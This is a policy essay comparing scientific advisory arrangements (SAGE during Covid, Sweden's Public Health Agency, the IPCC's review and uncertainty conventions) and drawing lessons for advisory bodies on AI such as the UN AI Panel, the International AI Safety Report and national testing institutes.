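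Suppose a government wants advice on AI-assisted cyberattacks against hospitals. To make the request workable, the minister might tell the advisers that the aim is to halve the number of attacks that interrupt patient care within two years, preferably without delaying ordinary software releases by more than 30 days. The minister would ask them to compare voluntary testing, compulsory testing and new security rules for hospitals by 1 June. They would also be asked to add any serious option the minister had left out, even one that broke the 30-day limit, and to estimate how much protection would be lost by keeping to the limit. "Is advanced AI safe?" would be too broad to answer by a deadline, and a prediction of one model's score on one hacking test would be too narrow to guide a law.

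### The single agreed statement

SAGE's practice of giving ministers one agreed view goes back to the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The chief scientific adviser would present SAGE's view, which relied heavily on modelling, to ministers on the crisis committee, who would then ask England's chief medical officer for a public health perspective. The two views could differ, and the committee spent time resolving the differences. Hine thought the committee was the wrong place to do this and recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

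The review was less strict about unity than that phrase suggests. It recommended that scientists resolve their differences beforehand, but only "if possible". It noted that the government's own guidance on unified advice allowed experts to record dissent, and that offering a range of views could be appropriate when a decision was finely balanced. SAGE's minutes presented unified advice but, as Hallett found, left out minority opinions.

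Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, made the best argument for a single statement. If Vallance and Whitty had given the prime minister a range of conflicting opinions, Van-Tam said, the prime minister would have asked which one to believe. The government would then have acted on one person's view instead of one that many specialists had tested. Agreeing a text was also fairly quick. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that it added at most two days. With cases doubling every three days, they would rise by about 60% in two days, so the delay mattered, but much less than the weeks in which lockdown went largely unexamined.

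Vallance rejected the idea that consensus meant compromise. The minutes might set out possibilities from A to F, explain why A or B was more likely than E or F, and say how confident the group was. In practice SAGE gave confidence ratings only occasionally, and Whitty said it should have done so more thoroughly from the beginning. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that presenting a single view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards one course of action.

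Whitty replied that ministers had other ways to learn about disagreements. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and departmental observers heard the debate themselves. This helped the people who were present, but it did much less for an official who had only the minutes, and nothing for a minister in Northern Ireland, whose health department passed on its own account of the advice.

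Hallett judged that the consensus method was effective on balance. She asked that future minutes state the group's confidence, explain what drives the main uncertainties and offer a range of options, but thought that recording every variant of opinion would take too long in a crisis. She is probably right about that, but the minutes should still include a few lines on the main opposing view and what would follow if it were correct. Most of the experts' views on the virus were at least spread around a shared centre. If AI advisers differ a hundredfold about the chance of a catastrophe, an agreed central estimate may be one that nobody in the group believes.

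### Groupthink, or a system that worked?

Two official investigations of this system reached conclusions that seem at first to conflict. In 2021 the Commons committees found "a degree of groupthink" among scientific advisers and ministers, but in 2025 Hallett concluded that the SAGE mechanism "did work well" and needed no fundamental change.

The MPs concentrated on the first weeks. They found that advisers had proposed slowing the virus gradually, without trying to stop it, and that all four UK governments had adopted this policy. On 13 March SAGE agreed unanimously that measures to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Three days later it called for strict distancing as soon as possible. Ministers and officials told the MPs that it had been hard to question a scientific consensus. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, had suspected that people without symptoms were spreading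 the disease, and regretted not overruling the advice.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. People may agree because they have read the same data, and the quick reversal could show that SAGE responded when the data changed. Vallance said the three-day doubling time became evident only in the days before it. Hancock and Cummings also had their own conduct to defend. The narrow choice of experts and the missing papers from China are better grounds for the finding.

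The prediction in the unanimous statement of 13 March was reasonable, since a second wave did come after the first lockdown ended. But it left out the value of delaying infections. The MPs pointed out that early suppression would have given the country months to improve treatment, build up testing and develop vaccines. A prediction about the shape of the epidemic was used as an argument against suppression, although it did not settle whether suppression was worthwhile.

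Hallett examined the whole two years and relied on detailed statements from scientists as well as politicians. She assessed the advisory system and the quality of its advice under pressure, and placed most of the blame for the late response on the four governments. But much of her evidence supports the MPs, including evidence of reliance on already familiar experts, missing minority views and slow work on lockdown. The two verdicts are compatible if SAGE worked well over the two years as a whole but badly in the few weeks when different advice would have mattered most.

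Vallance had tried to prevent groupthink by asking Sir Ian Boyd, a fellow scientist, to watch SAGE's meetings for signs of it. He also held separate brainstorming sessions that included outsiders, one of them on the question "what are we missing". He did not claim that these steps had succeeded. The problem in early March was what the agenda left out, and checks like these work only if the outsiders can add a neglected option to it.

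### "Following the science" in secret

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers or officials used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences. Whitty called the idea a misunderstanding and potentially misleading, because ministers also weighed economic, social and practical matters, as they should. The phrase also implied that science had given a single, fixed answer, so when the policy changed, people could reasonably wonder whether the science had been wrong.

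The claim to be following the science also did not describe what ministers later did. In September 2020 SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and the government declined. The same month the government ordered pubs to close at 10pm, and the Commons committees found no published SAGE paper or other evidence for that closing time. Both decisions may have been legitimate political choices, but a minister who claims to be following the science does not defend them as choices. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, did better in April 2020 when she told the public that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgements.

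For the first months, nobody outside government could check the claim. The Cabinet Office followed an established practice of releasing SAGE's minutes only after a crisis was over. The first papers appeared on 20 March, the participants' names on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May, more than four months after the first meeting. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, partly because of the secrecy. Hine had recommended in 2010 that SAGE publish its descriptive papers and forecasts at regular intervals, and that the chief scientific adviser brief respected scientists outside the group. Vallance, who pressed for publication in 2020, now believes the minutes should have been public from the start, because outside scrutiny helps protect against groupthink.

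The government published scientific advice but not the economic advice ministers received alongside it, which strengthened the impression that scientists were in charge. SAGE had no economic counterpart, although Vallance had suggested several times that one might be needed.

SAGE's own members often didn't know how ministers used their advice either. One chair of the behavioural group said its advice seemed to vanish into "a black hole", and Yardley could only guess which decisions it had affected. Whitty and Vallance kept ministers' discussions to themselves, which protected the advisers from pressure. But a group that never learns how its advice was used will find it hard to improve that advice.

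### Sweden's single agency

Sweden's government relied mainly on one body, the Public Health Agency, and largely followed its lead. The Corona Commission (2022) concluded that the government had depended too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments, for which a single person, its director-general, was ultimately responsible. The commission also criticised the government for delegating too much (Euronews, 2022). It wrote that the agency was "setting the pace" and that the government did not object (quoted in Lokmat Times).

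The health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected this. She told The Local that the government had led and made the decisions throughout, and that the agency consisted of hundreds of experts, not one. That is a fair point about expertise, but all those experts' advice reached the government through one institution. The commission found it strange that in July 2020 ministers accepted three scenarios for the whole year ahead and did not ask for regular analyses until late November. By 8 October, ministers had information suggesting that the pandemic might turn out worse than the agency's worst case.

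The commission thought Sweden was fundamentally correct to rely mainly on voluntary measures, and it doubted the need for long or repeated lockdowns. Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe, although its death rate was at times among the highest in spring 2020. But the commission thought the early measures were too few and too late, and that shopping centres and restaurants, for example, should have closed temporarily in mid-March.

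The commission's comparison of disease control with economic policy shows how much the standard of evidence matters. On disease control, Swedish law required measures to rest on science and proven experience, and the authorities waited for precision. On the economy, the government acted within days and accepted that some of the money would go to the wrong places. It spent only half of the more than 300 billion kronor it had set aside for special measures in 2020. The commission approved of the economic approach and likened precaution to a fire service that sends plenty of engines and recalls those it does not need.

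Britain took advice from a large, shifting group of outside scientists and Sweden from a permanent agency, yet both governments were slow to act in March 2020. Death tolls depend on too many other things to show which arrangement was better. But neither government had assigned anyone to make the best case for a policy that its official advisers had set aside.

### What the British government accepted in 2026

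UK Government (2026), the official reply to Hallett's recommendations, appeared on 25 March and broadly agreed with most of them. The Government Office for Science said it already kept a register of experts for SAGE. It promised to refresh the register and, during 2026, to revise how it selects experts to reach more disciplines, institutions and backgrounds.

Hallett had wanted regular open calls for applications, but the office called them a "longer-term ambition" that it would explore. It worried about the number of applicants and the cost of assessing them, and pointed out that no list could cover every emergency. Those concerns are reasonable, but without open calls the office may keep finding the people it already knows. By 2027 it will review the terms for SAGE's participants and write guidance on when to compensate universities and other employers whose staff give it a lot of their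 time. This smaller promise may help more, because it could widen the choice beyond people whose employers can afford to lend them.

The government kept more discretion over publication. Hallett had asked for scientific, economic and social advice to be released routinely at the earliest opportunity, with exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. In its reply, the government said that the office would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as soon as practicably possible", but made no specific promise about economic advice. The government of the day would weigh the risks of disclosure against factors that include the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

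Those two factors could justify secrecy in almost any new emergency. If an AI system caused an unfamiliar kind of serious harm, ministers could cite both on the first day. But advice is least mature in the first weeks, when outside experts have the best chance of catching a mistake, and BSE showed what can happen when officials withhold information because they fear the public's reaction.

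## Assessing evidence and stating confidence: the climate panel

SAGE often had only days to agree its advice, whereas the IPCC takes years over each assessment. IPCC authors follow written rules on how to review evidence, record disagreement and say how sure they are. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the panel in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and it does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of cutting emissions.

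### From outline to approved summary

Governments have most control at the beginning and end of a report. Under the panel's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013), experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to have the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget.

Governments bargain hard over the outline. The February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou that considered outlines for the current round ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). One draft heading had listed the move from unabated fossil fuels to electricity, storage and smart energy systems. Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action* reported that it became "Energy transitions". The new heading no longer obliges authors to write about fossil fuels, though the change may matter less than it seems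 because they still can.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, a small group of elected officers, chooses among the nominees and can also choose people nobody nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views, regions and experience, and report on how far it succeeded. Governments cannot appoint authors directly, but they elect the bureau, which *Politics of approval* identifies as their first opportunity to shape a report. The sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, had more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025).

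The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. A second draft goes to experts and governments together, and each government sends a single set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors who did not help write it. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantial comment. After the report is finished, the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, which SAGE's minutes did not do.

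Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, usually for a week, while authors sit on the podium and answer them. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the process, drawing partly on sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. When a few countries object to a sentence, the chair may send them to a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room. A wider dispute goes to a formal group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the dispute continues, the panel can note the disagreement in a footnote or in the meeting record, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence.

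Delegates can reword a statement, add caveats or remove it. In practice they cannot change its meaning without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the panel to severe criticism. They also cannot rewrite the underlying chapters. Governments "accept" those as a whole, which means they consider the chapters balanced but have not negotiated the text. After acceptance, authors may make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes.

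Authors also have some bargaining power. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day.

### What approval gains and what it costs

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that it leads governments to accept the summary as their own. Buck and colleagues explain that negotiators in the UN climate talks do not usually dispute a summary their governments have approved. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the text clearer, and some bring abstract statements closer to reality.

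However, a government can approve a report's summary and still distance itself from the report. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the meeting's record state that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

Critics of approval say it dilutes the science. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both touched on negotiations then under way. Some authors said afterwards that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of one for them. Authors may also censor themselves earlier, when they learn from government comments which statements will cause trouble. This evidence, which comes mainly from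 observers and participants, shows that dilution happens but not how much useful information readers lose. Anyone who distrusts a summary can still read the chapters.

Delay is now the more serious problem, though the week spent on approval causes little of it. Governments also set the timetable by consensus, so a few of them can block it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when the three main reports of the seventh assessment should appear. Many want all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later.

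There are reasons other than obstruction to want a slower timetable. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an account from the campaign group Third World Network, points out that the authors were not in place until August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. Governments have been arguing about the timetable since 2024, but their positions are not very far apart. The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest of the four options on the table and in July 2029, ten months later, under the slowest.

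On 4 December 2026 the panel agreed a budget for 2027, which averted a funding crisis, but it put off talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, as saying that work can continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

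### A common vocabulary for uncertainty

The panel defines words like "likely" because its hundreds of authors would otherwise use them differently. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two measures. One is likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen, which is expressed in seven standard terms.

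| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The categories overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is also "likely". If the evidence supports a narrower range or a full distribution, authors should give that instead.

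Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula determines the level, but confidence rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement.

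Confidence describes how well a finding is supported, which is separate from how probable an event is. A statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin might also answer "50%", but with much less evidence. Under the guidance, authors therefore may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. They should normally state a likelihood for an event only if their confidence in that figure is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report both and explain what the answer depends on.

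This rule would not allow a single probability for the worst AI outcomes. An IPCC author summarising the views of the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial exercise described earlier would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give the reasons for each view. That is more honest than a midpoint, but a minister cannot do much with the label alone. Under the guidance, authors should also describe the extremes of the range, which partly addresses this problem.

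Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down their own assessment before discussion starts. Authors must provide a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that shows how they got from the evidence to the finding. Both practices take little effort, and SAGE could have used them even in March 2020.

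The system is hard to apply consistently. *Confident, likely or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes that the panel has not updated the framework since 2010, although critics found that it was used unevenly and that the differences between its scales were unclear. If trained authors have trouble distinguishing likelihood from confidence, readers are unlikely to understand the difference without help.

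### How readers misread the terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Broomell and Por tested whether readers understood the words as the panel intended. They asked 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

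The volunteers fell into four groups. The first saw only the words, and the second could open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked. The third saw the official range beside the term in each sentence, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". The fourth saw narrower ranges within the official ones.

Without printed numbers, participants read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, when the panel meant less than 10%. Having the table available helped only slightly. Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. It also lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, which was still too high even though the correct range was on the screen.

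A much larger study in 2014 had the same result. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that it surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers who had the table interpreted the terms correctly 27% of the time, compared with 40% for those who saw numbers in the text. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and printed numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. In a separate American study, people's politics and beliefs about climate change affected how they read the words, but the numbers helped people of all views.

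The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better. But ministers are often laypeople in the subject too, and printing a number takes almost no effort. The evidence for printing numbers is strong, although the improvement is moderate and most readings in the larger study were still wrong.

Budescu and colleagues also recommend defining the event precisely and making each range as narrow as the evidence allows. An adviser who writes that a major AI-assisted cyberattack is "very unlikely" leaves the reader to guess both the event and the probability. The adviser could instead write, "It is very unlikely (2–5%) that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut power to a million British homes for more than 24 hours before the end of 2027." Readers can dispute that estimate, and in 2028 they can check whether such an attack happened.

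### Ice sheets in four numbers

The rules are hardest to apply when experts disagree about a process that could dominate the outcome. In sea-level projections, that process is rapid ice loss from Antarctica. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If warm water thins the shelves, the glaciers behind them speed up, and where the ground slopes down inland, their retreat may cause further retreat. Some researchers think tall ice cliffs could then collapse under their own weight. Nobody has observed this in a whole ice sheet, and models differ on how fast it could happen.

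In 2007 the panel's authors had new results that pointed to a much faster sea-level rise than earlier assessments had. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, explain that the authors could not agree on how far to trust the new methods behind these results, so they left the results out of the headline figures. The published range was 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The top of the 2001 range had been 0.88 metres, so anyone who compared the two headline figures might have thought the danger had shrunk.

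The 2007 summary disclosed that its range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, that faster flow might add another 0.1 to 0.2 metres, and that larger rises were possible. But a planner can copy "0.59 metres" into a design more easily than the caveats. Similarly, people repeated the BSE advisers' word "remote" without its conditions.

By 2013 the authors had enough evidence to include some of the faster ice flow. For the highest emissions scenario, they projected a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. They wrote that only a collapse of the Antarctic ice resting below sea level could raise the total substantially above that range, and they had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre.

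In 2021 the panel separated the processes behind sea-level rise that it broadly understood from those it did not. Its likely range for 2100 under very high emissions, 0.63 to 1.01 metres, included only processes in which it had at least medium confidence. It also presented a low-confidence case in which the rise approached 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. The panel based this case partly on a model of collapsing ice cliffs and partly on a formal survey of experts' judgements, and wrote that it could not rule the case out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

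Suppose a port authority wants a sea wall to last until 2100 and plans for the highest emissions. The table gives the increase in height that each report would have suggested, ignoring local differences and small changes in the baseline year.

| Report | Wall based on the headline range | Wall based on the whole summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 0.6 m | 0.8 m, with a warning that this is not an upper limit |
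| 2013 | 1 m | About 1.3 to 1.5 m, if "several tenths" means 0.3 to 0.5 m |
| 2021 | 1 m | 1 m now, with a plan for raising it to 2 m |

The top of the headline range rose by only three centimetres between 2013 and 2021, but the second case gave planners a good reason to change the design. The port could lay wider foundations, keep the land behind the wall free and watch the ice, instead of building a 2-metre wall at once. Britain's official climate projections of 2009 had already included an extreme scenario of up to 1.9 metres for testing coastal plans.

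The 2021 approach served readers better than the 2007 omission because it showed the disputed case separately from the main range. However, a hurried reader may take "low confidence" to mean that the outcome is improbable, when it means that the panel has limited trust in the estimate. The 2021 report also gave the 2-metre case no firm probability, so the port must decide for itself how much to spend on preparing for it.

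### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The 2007 assessment was arguably too cautious about weak evidence on ice sheets, but it was not cautious enough in a chapter on Asia. That chapter described the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt in that time.

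The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article about one scientist's speculation. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage, but the date stayed in. The panel admitted the mistake in January 2010. The mistake was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume and did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so line-by-line approval did not cover it.

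The panel then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, to examine its procedures. In a report that Hicks and Ward date to 31 August 2010, the council judged that the assessment process had worked well overall but needed better management and stronger review editors. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. The guidance of Mastrandrea and colleagues was partly a response to the report. The panel also created an executive committee and adopted rules on conflicts of interest.

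In May 2011 governments adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which passes the report to the current leaders of the relevant working group. If the chapter's authors agree that there is an error, they draft a correction and the panel posts it online. If they disagree, a small review group examines the passage. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it goes to at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. Each review allows two months to appoint the reviewers and two months for their response, so a contested claim could take eight months or more. When the authors accept an error but there is no agreement on how to word the correction, the panel publishes a "contested erratum" that describes the dispute.

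The procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes new evidence and differences of opinion. This stops critics from reopening every judgement, but a statement that was sound when written can go out of date and stay uncorrected until the next assessment.

The reforms also tightened the rules on literature that has not been peer reviewed. Authors must check the quality of every such source and may not use blogs or personal communications. Pearce and Mahony warn that stricter rules could shut out knowledge from places where few scientists work. The 2035 date is a weak argument for a ban, since an author who followed the citation back to the magazine would have seen how little evidence supported it.

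### What carries over to AI

The IPCC's timetable is too slow for AI. An AI assessment on the schedule of the sixth climate assessment would have begun in 2015, two years before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would have ended in early 2023, but its literature cutoff would have come before the release of ChatGPT. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs faster reporting, and the UN has asked its AI panel for a report every year. Line-by-line approval would be risky on that schedule, because a dispute that delays a climate report by ten months would take away most of an annual report's value.

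Climate scientists also share a physical theory. Those who disagree about Antarctica accept the same laws of heat and motion and roughly the same estimate of how much ice is there. Sea-level rises of 0.3 and 2 metres differ by a factor of about seven, while the two groups in the AI exercise differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The AI groups had no accepted theory from which to calculate how a system far more capable than today's would behave. High agreement among AI experts may therefore be rare on the largest questions, and an assessment that reports only what everyone accepts would omit those questions, as the 2007 report omitted the ice sheets.

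The third difference is access to data. Temperature records and satellite measurements are mostly public. An IPCC author who relies on unpublished material must hand over a copy, which reviewers can ask to see. AI developers would often refuse to share such material, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. The IPCC's ban on citing blogs would also exclude important results that AI companies and independent evaluators publish there.

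An AI panel can use several of the climate panel's working methods because they do not depend on slow science or public data. It can ask its members for private estimates before they meet, print numerical probabilities beside words such as "likely", and publish reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. It can also copy the two-part projection of 2021. For example, it might give a likely range for losses from AI-assisted fraud, where past cases can be counted, and present loss of human control over AI as a separate low-confidence case, with the reasoning on each side.

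An AI panel should change the error procedure so that new evidence can reopen a finding, as in the electricity-grid example. It should also set a review date for each important finding. A finding about what AI agents can do might need review after three months, and one about how courts assign liability after two years.

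## Choosing an advisory body for AI

By the end of 2026, governments could take advice on AI from a UN panel, an international report, national testing institutes and an EU committee, and researchers had proposed several alternatives. Each option involves trade-offs. Bodies that can publish quickly tend to have weaker government backing, and those that can test unreleased models usually answer to a single government.

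### The UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has the broadest remit. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the UN one summary report a year and can add short thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They may not prescribe policy, and their work covers only civilian uses. The civilian limit is hard to apply because a model that can break into a power company's computers is as useful to an army as to a criminal gang.

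More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 to three-year terms in February 2026. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

States set up the Panel by adopting a resolution without a vote. Six months later, the Assembly voted 117–2 to appoint the Panel's members, and news reports often mistake this for the vote that set it up. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States asked for the vote, calling the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine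 objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, as Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.

The members had four and a half months to produce something for a UN meeting in Geneva in July. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, described their process in a June briefing to the General Assembly, transcribed in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and all 40 met every week, mostly online. After a meeting in Madrid in April, a small group with at least one volunteer from each working group took over urgent editorial decisions. Any other member could attend its meetings.

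The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its report on 1 July 2026 and called it preliminary because there had been no time for a comprehensive one. The Panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. Co-chair Maria Ressa told the Assembly that a text 40 people had to agree on was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Panel will present its first full report in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

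### What the resolution left open

The climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have a plenary, a body of all member states that decides the rules. The UN resolution did not create one for AI. It also left out rules of procedure, so the Panel's members had to decide for themselves how to choose evidence, review drafts and settle disputes. After the vote in February, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish such rules.

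In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, attributes the gap to politics. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. States could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text.

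Having no plenary gives the Panel extra work, but it also lets the Panel change its working methods in a week, without waiting for governments to agree. But because the Panel writes its own rules, it alone is responsible if they look unfair. It could publish the rules and its reasons for them with little effort.

Oweke writes that states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat, because UN agencies compete for control of AI work. The resolution names no host and asks the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN. But according to the Panel's FAQ, the office does coordinate the secretariat, under its head, Amandeep Gill, with staff from two other UN agencies, ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

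The Panel's future is also undecided. At the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may consider whether to continue the Panel, although its members' terms run until February 2029. Governments will probably judge the Panel on one full report and a handful of briefs.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and appointed Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates also came out in late 2025, because a yearly report was falling behind the technology.

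Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate people to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the UK government's 2024 notice about the report. Panel members comment on drafts and can have their dissent noted, but the chair has the final say on the text. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists the limits of this arrangement in the first edition: it covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, most of the countries involved were rich, and the writers used published sources, with no way to take in classified or company data.

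A narrow subject and a single responsible editor help the writers of the International AI Safety Report go into technical depth quickly. They also make the report easier for an unconvinced government to ignore, because that government never had to approve the text. Bengio's role in both the report and the UN AI Panel helps the two avoid duplicating work, but a government that distrusts his judgement in one will not get a fully independent second opinion from the other.

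### Testing institutes, the EU's panel and the US task force

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Officials hire their staff through ordinary recruitment, so neither has an appointed membership to balance. Developers give them access to some models, including unreleased ones, mainly through voluntary agreements. An institute that already has a model running can report a test result within days.

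Pouget and colleagues rated a network of such institutes as only "mixed" on independence, because governments pay for them and can redirect them. Later events support that rating. In 2025 both governments, rather than the institutes' scientists, decided to take "safety" out of their institute's name and put more emphasis on national security, though the change may have been sensible.

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects the members, who must have no ties to AI developers, and its rules allow up to 60 of them with two-year terms. The panel helps the EU's AI Office decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and how to test them. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, and the Commission may then investigate. If the panel needs information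 from a developer, it can ask the Commission to demand that information. The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report have no comparable legal way to get evidence from companies.

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The other members are Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, and consumer, public interest and religious groups (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The announcement did not specify the force's powers or who would oversee it (The News International, 2026, *Trump's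 Super Intelligence Force*).

This is a group of senior officials who coordinate policy, and none of the four holds a scientific post. It could still become the most influential of these bodies, because its members can act on what they hear and its leader has access to intelligence. But it would need someone to supply expert assessments, and the announcement assigned that job to no one.

### Four forms compared

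Most of these bodies take one of four basic forms. The table compares them as they usually work.

| Form | Speed | Independence | Access to secret evidence | Authority with governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing committee, such as the UN AI Panel or the EU's scientific panel | Weeks to months | High if members choose their own topics and hold no conflicting post | Little, unless a law provides it, as in the EU | Moderate; depends on who appointed the members |
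| Emergency group, such as SAGE | Days | Moderate; officials choose the experts and most of the questions | Whatever the government holds and will share | High with the government that convened it, low elsewhere |
| Intergovernmental assessment, such as the IPCC | Years | Scientists write the chapters, but governments approve the summary | Very little, because reviewers must be able to check the sources | High, because governments have agreed the summary |
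| Technical institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Days to weeks | Independent of developers but not of ministers | The best of the four, if developers cooperate | High at home, limited abroad |

The International AI Safety Report falls between two of these forms. Governments commissioned it, as they would an intergovernmental assessment, but they don't approve the text.

No form of advisory body does well on every criterion, and some of the reasons are hard to fix through better design. Governments respect the climate panel's summaries partly because they spent a week arguing over them, so a faster process would earn less respect. An institute gets to see secret models because developers trust it to keep them confidential, but that confidentiality makes its conclusions harder for other countries to check.

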